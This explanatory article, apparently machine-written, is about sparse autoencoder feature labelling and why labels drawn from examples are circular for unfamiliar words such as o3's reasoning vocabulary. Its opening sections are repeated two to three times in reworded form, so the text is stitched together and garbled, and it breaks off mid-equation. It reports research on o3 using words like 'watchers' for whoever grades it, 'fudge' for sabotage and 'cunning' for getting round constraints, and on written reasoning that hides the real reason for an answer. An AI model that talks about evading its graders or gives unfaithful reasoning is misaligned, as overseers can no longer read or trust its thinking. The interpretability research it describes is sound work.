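# Why labels drawn from examples are circular for sparse autoencoder features that fire on unfamiliar words

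## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and why use one to interpret an unfamiliar word?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal state, which is a long, unreadable list of numbers. The SAE re-expresses that list using a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A second language model usually writes a short label for each feature after reading passages that activate it. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar word in a model's output can then look up which features respond to it and read their labels. But the passages used to write a label may contain the same word, and the label then rests on a guess about the word it is supposed to explain.

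### How an SAE splits an activation

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position using information from earlier positions. The list at a given position after a given layer is called an activation. The token "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, but after several layers its activation in a sentence about a river differs from its activation in a sentence about a loan. The activation is therefore more useful than the token for finding a word's sense in context.

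The individual numbers in an activation, called neurons, are mostly hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons, or direction. This works if only a few properties are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

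It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a list of feature strengths f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry f_i is the strength of feature i on that token, and the feature "fires" when the entry is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

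x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss small, while the language model itself stays as it was:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets its weight. Bricken and colleagues also subtract the decoder's constant from x before encoding, which is equivalent to choosing a different b_enc. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Each SAE's full set of features, called its dictionary, contained between 512 and 131,072 features.

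A small example shows what the loss rewards. Suppose an activation is x = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 on (1, 0) and 4 on (0, 1) rebuild x exactly, and so does a strength of 5 on (0.6, 0.8) alone. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so the single feature has the lower loss. This is true whether or not (0.6, 0.8) matches something people have a word for.

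No term in the loss measures whether a person could name the feature. The method rests on the hope that sparse features will be interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues argue that the typical feature in their main dictionary is. But they also looked for a single number that would tell them whether an SAE was working, and report that they found nothing satisfactory. Their criteria for a good decomposition went well beyond the loss: an intelligible account of when each feature fires, a consistent account of its effects on later layers, and a set of features that together explain much of what the layer does. They left open whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A feature's label comes from outside the SAE, after training. Evidence about the feature's effects on the model's output also comes later and isn't used in training,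 so it can serve as a check on the label.

### Three ways for a word to be unfamiliar

"Novel term" covers cases that pose different problems. The simplest is an invented string that does not occur in the model's training text. A tokenizer normally breaks such a string into familiar pieces, so any meaning it has for the model may be spread over several positions. Researchers can also add a new token. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues froze all the weights of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained only the embedding of one added token. The training prompts asked for "a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap, and the replies illustrated its intended meaning, for instance by being one sentence long.

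When a name is defined only in the prompt, its embedding doesn't carry the definition. If a user writes that "Marlow" will stand for a certain spreadsheet, the model's later layers have to bring that meaning in from the earlier text, and they may fail. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced their trained token with ten worked examples in the prompt, Gemma fell far short of what it did with the trained token, though the much stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro followed the implied definition quite well. We therefore have to check whether a model picked up the definition at all before asking what the name means to it.

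A familiar word used in a shifted sense is the hardest kind of unfamiliar word to notice, because it looks like ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues found one by accident when they asked Gemma for synonyms of their single-sentence token and the list included "lack". They then put "Give me a lack answer" after ordinary questions, without the added token, and Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, a separate model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. For both models, "lack" worked as a request for brevity, which an English speaker wouldn't expect. Ordinary text mostly uses "lack" in its usual sense, so a collection of passages containing the word would mostly point a reader towards the wrong meaning.

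### The vocabulary of o3

The best-known real case comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In September 2025, the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI published a paper on training models not to scheme, which included long extracts from o3's reasoning. In these extracts, words such as "disclaim", "vantage", "overshadow" and "illusions" kept appearing where they made no obvious sense. One extract reads "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and keeps repeating itself.

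The paper's researchers found such words by comparing their frequency in the reasoning with their frequency in general web text and picking the extreme outliers. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) cites the figures for "marinade", a word of the same family, which o3 used at 8,344 times its normal rate on science questions and 6,943 times on alignment tests. Ratios of that size rule out chance. The figures also count against the idea that o3 used the word to hide its intentions from human readers, since it was about a fifth more common on the science questions, where there was little to hide. However, the ratios don't show whether the word is a coined term or a verbal tic, because either would produce them.

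The words may be padding. Jozdien, who has written a paper on illegible reasoning, suggested in a comment on 1a3orn's post that the tokens' meanings play no part in the reasoning, but that the tokens may still help because each one gives the model another pass through its layers. 1a3orn offers a variant in which filler pushes a stale line of thought further back in the text and so makes room for a new one. In one extract that fits this rather well, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Let's step back", and returns to the question.

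1a3orn also gives the clearest statement of a second account, that the words are over-learned habits. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a successful attempt makes everything in it a little more likely in future, including a stumble or a pointless repetition that happened to follow some good reasoning. If this is right, deleting the words should barely affect performance, whereas deleting the terms of a working private language should lower it a lot. But a drop in performance would not be clear evidence of a private language because, as Jozdien pointed out, a model without its usual tokens is also in an unusual situation and may do worse for that reason alone.

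Evidence from other models has not settled the point. Jozdien's paper reported that reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, sometimes produce illegible text and seem to make some use of it. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment through a different hosting company. The average illegibility score, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from about a fifth to zero. The more legible version also got more answers right. Jozdien accepted that a faulty set-up had probably contaminated the original results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but maintained that the results on usefulness were still interesting. So at least some apparent private language was nonsense produced by a faulty set-up. This finding concerns R1, though, and nobody has suggested that a hosting fault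 produced o3's vocabulary.

On the remaining account, the words are meaningful but their meanings have changed. The best evidence is from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), in which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and counted uses of "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". All three became more common and increasingly referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be checking or grading the model's work. These uses were hard to spot and took extensive reading by hand to find. "Redwood", from the name of the research group Redwood Research, similarly came to refer to nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (2026), Andresen collects similar glosses ("fudge" for sabotage, "cunning"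 for getting round a constraint) but notes that the meanings of "overshadows" and "illusions" seem to vary with context and that some combinations are hard to interpret.

There is a theoretical reason to expect drift. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define a model's drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between human language and the model's output. They prove that drift has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the final answer, because the reward adds up the probability of the right answer over all possible chains of thought, regardless of their wording. Training on worked examples does limit drift. They note that the theorem shows only that reward training permits unlimited drift, not that drift will happen. They tested three models of 1 to 1.5 billion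 parameters on one set of school mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, reasoning became harder to follow in the two models for which the task was new, but not in the third, which could already largely solve it. In one trace, the model treats the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. The words are ordinary, but what they refer to has shifted, which is very different from "illusions illusions marinade".

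I would not expect one of these accounts to cover everything, and some of the people involved do not either.

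## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and why use one to interpret an unfamiliar word?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a language model. That state is a long, unreadable list of numbers. The SAE represents it with a much larger set of units called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A second language model usually gives each feature a short label after reading passages on which the feature is active. A researcher who meets a strange word in a model's output can then look up which features respond to it and read their labels. But the passages used to write a label may contain the same strange word, in which case the label depends on a guess about the meaning it is supposed to explain.

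### How an SAE splits an activation

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites the list at every position, drawing on the positions before it. The list at a given position after a given layer is called an activation. The token "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, but after several layers its activation in a sentence about a loan differs from its activation in a sentence about a river. The activation is therefore a better guide than the token to a word's meaning in context.

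## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and why use one to interpret an unfamiliar word?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal state, which is a long, unreadable list of numbers. The SAE represents that state with a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A second language model usually writes a short label for each feature after reading passages that activate it. A researcher who meets a strange word in a model's output can then look up which features respond to it and read their labels. But the passages behind a label may contain the same strange word, in which case the label depends on a guess at what the word means.

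### How an SAE splits an activation

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites the list at every position, drawing on the positions before it. The list at a given position after a given layer is called an activation. The token "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, but after several layers its activation in a sentence about a river differs from its activation in a sentence about a loan. The activation is therefore a better place than the token to look for a word's meaning in context.

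The individual numbers in an activation, called neurons, mostly don't help us interpret it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons. It can do this if each property has its own combination of neurons, called a direction, and only a few properties are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

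It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a list of feature strengths f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry f_i is the strength of feature i on that token, and the feature "fires" when the entry is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

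x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss small, while the language model itself stays as it was:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the features. Bricken and colleagues also subtract the decoder's constant from x before encoding, which is equivalent to changing b_enc. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries (full sets of features) that ranged in size from 512 to 131,072.

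As a toy example, take the activation x = (3, 4) and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 on (1, 0) and 4 on (0, 1) rebuild x exactly, and so does a strength of 5 on (0.6, 0.8) alone. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. This would be true whether or not (0.6, 0.8) matched something people have a word for.

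No term in the loss measures whether a person could name the feature. The method relies on the hope that sparse features will also be readable, and Bricken and colleagues argue that their typical feature is. But they also looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, and report finding none that was satisfactory. Their criteria for a good decomposition went well beyond the loss. They wanted to be able to understand when each feature fires and how it affects later layers, and they wanted the features together to explain much of what the layer does. They left open whether models actually consist of features or whether features are just a convenient way to describe them. A feature's label is added after training, from outside the SAE. Evidence about the feature's effects on the model's output also comes from outside, and it can serve as a check because training never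 uses it.

### Three ways for a word to be unfamiliar

"Novel term" covers cases that pose different problems. The simplest is an invented string that does not occur in the model's training text. A tokenizer normally splits such a string into familiar pieces, so any meaning it has for the model may be spread across several positions. Researchers can also add a new token to the model's vocabulary. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained only the embedding of one added token. The training prompts used the new token as an adjective for the kind of answer wanted, and the replies showed its intended meaning, for instance by being a single sentence long.

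If a user writes in a prompt that "Marlow" will stand for a certain spreadsheet, the embedding of "Marlow" doesn't contain that definition. The later layers have to bring it in from the earlier text, and they may fail to. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced their trained token with ten worked examples in the prompt, the much stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro followed the implied definition quite well, but Gemma did far worse than it had with the trained token. One therefore has to check whether a model took up the definition before asking what a prompt-defined name means to it.

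A familiar word used in a shifted sense is the hardest case to notice because it looks like ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues found one by accident when they asked Gemma for synonyms of their single-sentence token and the list included "lack". They then put "Give me a lack answer" after ordinary questions, without the added token. Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. For both models, "lack" worked as a request for brevity, which few English speakers would have predicted. Ordinary text is full of "lack" in its usual sense, so passages containing the word would mostly point a reader towards the wrong meaning.

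### The vocabulary of o3

The best-known real case comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In September 2025, the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI published a paper on training models not to scheme that included extracts from o3's chain of thought. Words such as "disclaim", "vantage", "overshadow" and "illusions" repeatedly appeared where they made no obvious sense. One extract reads "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and goes on repeating itself.

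The researchers found such words by comparing word frequencies in the reasoning with those in general web text and picking out the extreme outliers. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, cites figures for "marinade", which o3 used at 8,344 times its normal rate on science questions and 6,943 times on alignment tests. 1a3orn points out that this counts against the idea that o3 used the word to hide its intentions from human readers, since the word was about a fifth more common on the science questions, where there was little to hide. The ratios don't show whether a word is a coined term or a verbal tic, because either would produce them.

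Some think the words are padding. Jozdien, who has written a paper on illegible reasoning, suggested in a comment on 1a3orn's post that the words' meanings play no part in the reasoning but that the tokens may still help, perhaps because each extra one gives the model another pass through its layers. 1a3orn suggests a variant, that filler pushes a stale line of reasoning further back in the text and so makes room for a new one. In one extract that fits this rather well, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Let's step back", and returns to the question.

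1a3orn also raises the possibility that the words are over-learned habits. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes everything in a successful attempt a little more likely in future, including a pointless repetition that happened to follow some good reasoning. If this is right, deleting the words should barely affect the model's performance, if at all, whereas deleting the terms of a working private language should make it much worse. But as Jozdien observed, a model without its usual tokens is also in an unusual situation, and may do worse for that reason alone.

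Evidence from other models has not settled the point. Jozdien's paper reported that reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, sometimes produce illegible text and seem to make some use of it. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment through a different hosting company. The average illegibility score, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from about a fifth to zero. The more legible version also got more answers right. Jozdien found this convincing and conceded that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but maintained that the results on usefulness were still interesting. So at least some apparent private language came from a poorly hosted copy of a model. This warning concerns R1 as run by outsiders, whereas the o3 extracts come from OpenAI's own work.

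Others hold that the words have real meanings, which have shifted. The best evidence is in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya counted uses of "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" during part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. All three words became more common and increasingly referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be checking or grading the work. These uses were hard to spot, and finding them took extensive reading by hand. In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (2026), Andresen collects similar glosses ("fudge" for sabotage, "cunning" for getting round a constraint) but notes that the meanings of "overshadows" and "illusions" seem to vary with context and that some combinations resist interpretation.

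Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to take drift seriously. They define drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between human language and the model's output. They prove that drift has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the final answer. This reward adds up the probability of the right answer over all possible chains of thought, so the wording of the chain can change without any loss of reward. Training on worked examples does impose a limit. The theorem shows that reward-based training permits drift, but Sullivan and Koller note that it does not by itself make drift happen. Their experiments used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a single set of school mathematics problems. The task was new to Llama and Gemma, and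 their reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on worked examples. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems. One trace confuses the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog, which is a shift in reference but in ordinary words, unlike "illusions illusions marinade".

No single account is likely to cover every case. OpenAI's researchers distinguish words like "watchers" from "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which they describe as sometimes appearing in degenerate reasoning. Schoen strongly agreed with Jozdien's comment about tokens that help without being part of the reasoning. Yet one of the researchers' extracts, from before safety training, contains "They can inspect vantage of conversation", where "vantage" takes the place of a noun like "record" or "transcript". The same word may be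 padding in one passage and carry a meaning in another, so each occurrence needs interpreting, and a glossary with one entry per word would miss the difference.

The problem also occurs in models other than o3. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes an account of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that mentions illegible reasoning in a few of their training environments. Andresen reports, however, that OpenAI's later models became steadily more legible from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

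### Why the model's own account is not enough

An obvious way to interpret an unfamiliar word is to ask the model what it means. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with seven trained tokens. They asked Gemma to describe each token, replaced the token in the prompt with the description, and measured how much of the gap between Gemma's default behaviour and the training examples the description closed. The tokens themselves closed 92% of the gap on average, long descriptions 83%, and the first synonym on Gemma's list 25%. At least one description clearly failed. It closed 32% of the gap, while its token, which made Gemma overuse the word "like", closed 103%.

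"Lack" passed the test, but its ordinary meaning would have given a reader the wrong idea of what the token did. Gemma described a token for deliberately incorrect answers in terms of truncated sentences and missing words, without mentioning error. The test also needs a behaviour to count, such as the number of sentences in a reply, and it is hard to say what one would count for "vantage".

The reasoning around a word is no more reliable as a guide. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens do not faithfully explain the model's computation, even though they are an important part of producing the answer and a reader can sometimes follow them as logical steps. Andresen describes experiments that put a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The hint swayed the model's answer, but the written reasoning gave some other justification. If o3 had written a definition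 of "vantage" beside the word, we would have needed to explain that definition too.

Another of Sullivan and Koller's results suggests a problem with asking a different model what the word means. They trained each model five times from different random seeds, showed part of one run's reasoning to the other runs, and had them guess the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the runs trained with reinforcement learning were worse at this than the runs trained on worked examples. Each reinforcement learning run seems to have changed in its own way. Even a model closely related to the one that produced a word evidently may not understand it, and the label for a feature is also written by a different model.

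Features avoid some of these problems. An SAE works on the activation at the word itself, gives a separate result for each occurrence, and needs no report from the model. It can also link an unfamiliar word to ordinary ones. Suppose a feature fires on "vantage" in a passage about running code, and also on "log", "transcript" and "audit trail" in everyday prose. That would support reading "vantage" as a record that someone can inspect, based on passages that do not contain the word.

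Nobody outside OpenAI can try this on o3, because the model's weights are not public, and *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes the difficulty of reproducing the behaviour in open models. Even with full access, a researcher would know only the feature's direction and how strongly it fired until somebody labelled it.

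## How does a feature get its label from examples?

People used to label features by hand, reading passages on which a feature fires and looking for something the passages share. They can't do this for a dictionary with a million features, so a language model now does it.

The procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to single neurons. They had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the OpenAI team ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and used the 20 on which a neuron was most active, having found that texts that strongly activated a neuron helped GPT-4 more than random ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that each prompt contained five excerpts of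 64 tokens each, with every activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10.

GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only that explanation and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of some other text. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored. Most explanations scored poorly, though OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. OpenAI also noted that a neuron may respond to many unrelated things, which no short phrase can cover.

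SAE features should be easier to interpret than neurons, so they were an obvious next target. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used almost the same protocol in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments on which a feature fired most strongly, then had GPT-3.5 predict the feature's activations on five more strong fragments and five random ones.

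### From raw text to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, redesigned the procedure so it could cover whole dictionaries. Their code is now Delphi, a library maintained by the research group EleutherAI. *Automating interpretability with agents* calls Delphi the current standard for labelling SAE features.

The first step is to run the language model and its SAE over a large body of text and record where and how strongly each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens. This was too little text for some features. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of the features in each layer fired fewer than 200 times, and 15% never fired. When they switched to text closer to what the SAE had been trained on, only 1% never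 fired. The choice of text therefore affects both whether a feature gets a label and what the label is.

Next, the pipeline picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature fires. It puts double angle brackets around the tokens where the feature fires and lists the activation strengths after each passage. In one of the worked examples that come with the explainer's instructions, the marked words are "over the moon", with strengths of 5, 5 and 9.

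The prompt then instructs the explainer to describe concisely what the marked texts have in common, without listing alternative interpretations. The explainer need not mention uninformative examples. For the worked example and two similar ones, the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." Instructions like these produce tidy labels, but they also let the explainer ignore a passage that doesn't fit. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200 with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer.

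Other groups choose the examples differently. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the explainer ten random passages on which the feature fires and ten on which it doesn't. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) treats the ten strongest passages as the standard choice. Of 258 features in a small model that fired at least once on that paper's main sample of text, only 143 had ten activating passages, and a label for one of the others could be based on a single passage.

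### Three ways to score a label

Once a feature has a label, a scorer uses it to predict where the feature fires in further text. The three common scores differ in what the scorer has to predict.

Simulation is the score that Bills and colleagues introduced. The scorer predicts a strength p_t for every token t in a set of passages, and the score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true strengths a_t:

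r = Σ (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √[Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (p_t − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are averages over all the tokens. Suppose a feature fires at strength 10 on the third of four tokens and does not fire on the rest. Predictions of 0, 0, 5, 0 score a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. Predictions of 0, 5, 5, 0 score 0.58, because the scorer also predicted activation on the second token. A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than chance.

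Simulation is hard to use for rare features. Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature on only 640 tokens, and a random sample of that size would probably contain strong activations for only the most common features. Like others, they therefore mixed passages that strongly activated the feature with random ones. Simulation is also expensive because it requires a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that it costs about $3,600 per 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing.

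In detection, the scorer sees whole passages with nothing marked and says which of them activate the feature. The usual summary is balanced accuracy:

score = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

A July 2024 EleutherAI post about an early version of the pipeline used the example of a feature that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The post's detection test had 50 activating passages and 20 random non-activating ones. If 30 of the activating passages contained "don't stop", the other 20 contained "won't stop", and the label were "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", a careful scorer would accept the 30, wrongly reject the other 20, and correctly reject all 20 non-activating passages. The scorer would be right on 30/50 = 0.6 of the activating passages and 20/20 = 1 of the non-activating ones, so the label would score ½ × (0.6 +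 1) = 0.8.

The balancing matters because the two groups differ in size. A scorer that accepted everything would be right on 50 of 70 passages (71%), but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Some papers, including the one by van der Ben and colleagues, instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random activating passage ranks above a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

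Fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marks fit the label. In EleutherAI's original version, all the passages activated the feature, but in two out of every seven the marks were on randomly chosen tokens that didn't activate it. The score is again a balanced accuracy. In the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the incorrectly marked passages don't activate the feature at all. These details affect the result. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a rule that just counts the marks can beat the language models that scored the Neuronpedia runs.

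A label can score well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label was about verbs that "link a subject to additional information", typically in formal or descriptive writing. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" fitted the description. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because nearly any passage contains a verb like that. The label for another feature, which fires on parts of web addresses, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of the address the feature fired on.

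### What the choice of examples does

An explainer given only the strongest examples tends to write a narrow label. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 passages: taking the strongest, drawing at random from all activating passages, and drawing evenly from different levels of strength. They scored every label on passages from the whole range. The median detection score was 0.72 for the strongest examples and 0.74 for each of the other two methods. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for the strongest examples, 0.76 for random sampling and 0.77 for even sampling. A label taken from another feature scored 0.51 on both tests.

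These differences are small, but individual features show larger ones. One feature's label, drawn from its strongest examples, was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature evidently responds to a string of letters at least as much as to an idea, which was not clear from the strongest examples alone.

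A wider sample can also make a label worse. The strongest examples for another feature were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the resulting label scored 0.89 on detection. Given random examples, the explainer wrote a vague label about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. EleutherAI observed that weak activations tend to be less related to what the feature mainly represents, so adding them can obscure a clear pattern.

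How strongly the examples activate a feature should matter for unfamiliar words, although nobody seems to have tested this. Labels written from the most strongly activating passages lose accuracy fastest on weakly activating text. If an unfamiliar word activates the feature only weakly, such a label is at its least reliable on that word. A test that uses only strongly activating passages will not reveal the problem, because the label was written from similar passages.

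In November 2026, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues reported a related problem in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They had trained SAEs with about a million features each on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The strongest passages for a feature were often very similar, so the explainer tended to describe the surface pattern they shared. If the five strongest passages all contain "terms and conditions", for instance, the explainer may name that phrase even though the feature responds to legal boilerplate in general. To counter this, they showed the explainer five of the strongest passages and five random ones from the rest. They mention the problem only while describing their pipeline and don't quantify it, but it fits the measurements by Paulo and colleagues on models that are not mixtures of experts.

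A feature's label also depends partly on which passages happen to be drawn. Van der Ben and colleagues repeatedly drew ten passages from the hundred that activated a feature most strongly and wrote a new label each time. The simulation scores for the same feature agreed no better than chance.

The non-activating passages matter as much as the activating ones because they determine which mistakes the score can reveal. For example, the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for the "stop" feature described earlier, but the scorer accepts all 50 activating passages. If the 20 non-activating passages are chosen at random, probably none will contain "stop", so the scorer will reject them all and the label will get a perfect 1. If all 20 instead mention a bus stop or a full stop, the scorer will accept them too, and the score will fall to ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5.

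Random negatives are nevertheless the usual choice. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives cannot show whether a feature fires on a token everywhere or only in a certain context, because the token rarely appears in them. They suggest taking harder negatives from similar features, those with nearby decoder directions. EleutherAI had tried this in 2024 but put the results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for similar features firing on the same text.

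### What the explainer does not see

A stronger explainer helps only up to a point. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score rose from 0.70 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.74 with the 70-billion version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher, at 0.75, and a human scored 0.74. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made no real difference. The evidence in the prompt probably now limits the scores more than the explainer's skill at reading it does.

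That evidence leaves out most of the language model's input. In the Delphi experiments, the model had up to 256 tokens of context, but the explainer got 32. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do poorly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. This is an obvious problem for names defined in a prompt. If a user defines "Marlow" and first uses the name a hundred tokens later, the explainer may be given the use without the definition.

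The explainer's examples also don't normally include passages where the feature doesn't fire. Forty passages with "stop" marked in each can't show whether the feature needs the surrounding words or would fire on "stop" anywhere. EleutherAI tested this on GPT-2 without using labels. It took features that fired on only a few different tokens, put each token into a string of 19 random ones, and ran the string through the model. In the early layers, a substantial share of the sampled features still fired. These single-token features respond to a particular token whatever it means in context, but an explainer could easily give one of them a label about meaning.

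The prompt usually also omits the feature's direction, the other features active on the same token, and the feature's effect on the model's output. Some pipelines add output effects. Zhuo and colleagues list the ten tokens that a feature most promotes and the ten it most suppresses, and they let the explainer answer "Uninterpretable". EleutherAI found that adding this kind of information did not significantly raise scores, but its scores measured only how well a label predicts where a feature fires.

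The explainer never receives the text that a later user wants to understand. It writes the label once, from the passages the pipeline collected, and the label stays attached to the feature. Jiang and colleagues worked with an existing set of 61,521 labels for a model's features, but when they compared the outputs of different models, they relabelled the 200 most relevant features because they expected some of the stored labels to be bad. OpenAI had warned more generally in 2023 that such an explanation describes a correlation, so even one with a high score may fail badly on text unlike the text it came from.

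## Why is the label circular when the examples contain the word in question?

Suppose a language model does office work on people's computers and keeps writing "ledger" in its reasoning, as in "The ledger rules out deleting files, so I'll ask first." The work has nothing to do with money. A researcher who wants to know what the model means by "ledger" runs its SAE over a large collection of this reasoning, finds a feature that fires strongly on the word, and has an explainer label it. The explainer labels it "financial records and accounts".

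A label drawn from these examples tells the researcher almost nothing about the model. The feature fires on "ledger", so the pipeline selects passages that contain "ledger". With the set-up that Paulo and colleagues used, it would mark the word in 40 passages and ask the explainer what the marked texts have in common, which is a word that nobody has interpreted yet. The explainer bases its label on the ordinary English meaning of "ledger", an account book. The researcher then takes the label as evidence that "ledger" has something to do with accounts in this model, although a dictionary would have given the same answer without an SAE.

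Bayes' rule shows what has gone wrong. Let M be the hypothesis that the model uses "ledger" for financial records, and L the event that the explainer writes "financial records" as the label. Then:

P(M | L) / P(not M | L) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(L | M) / P(L | not M)]

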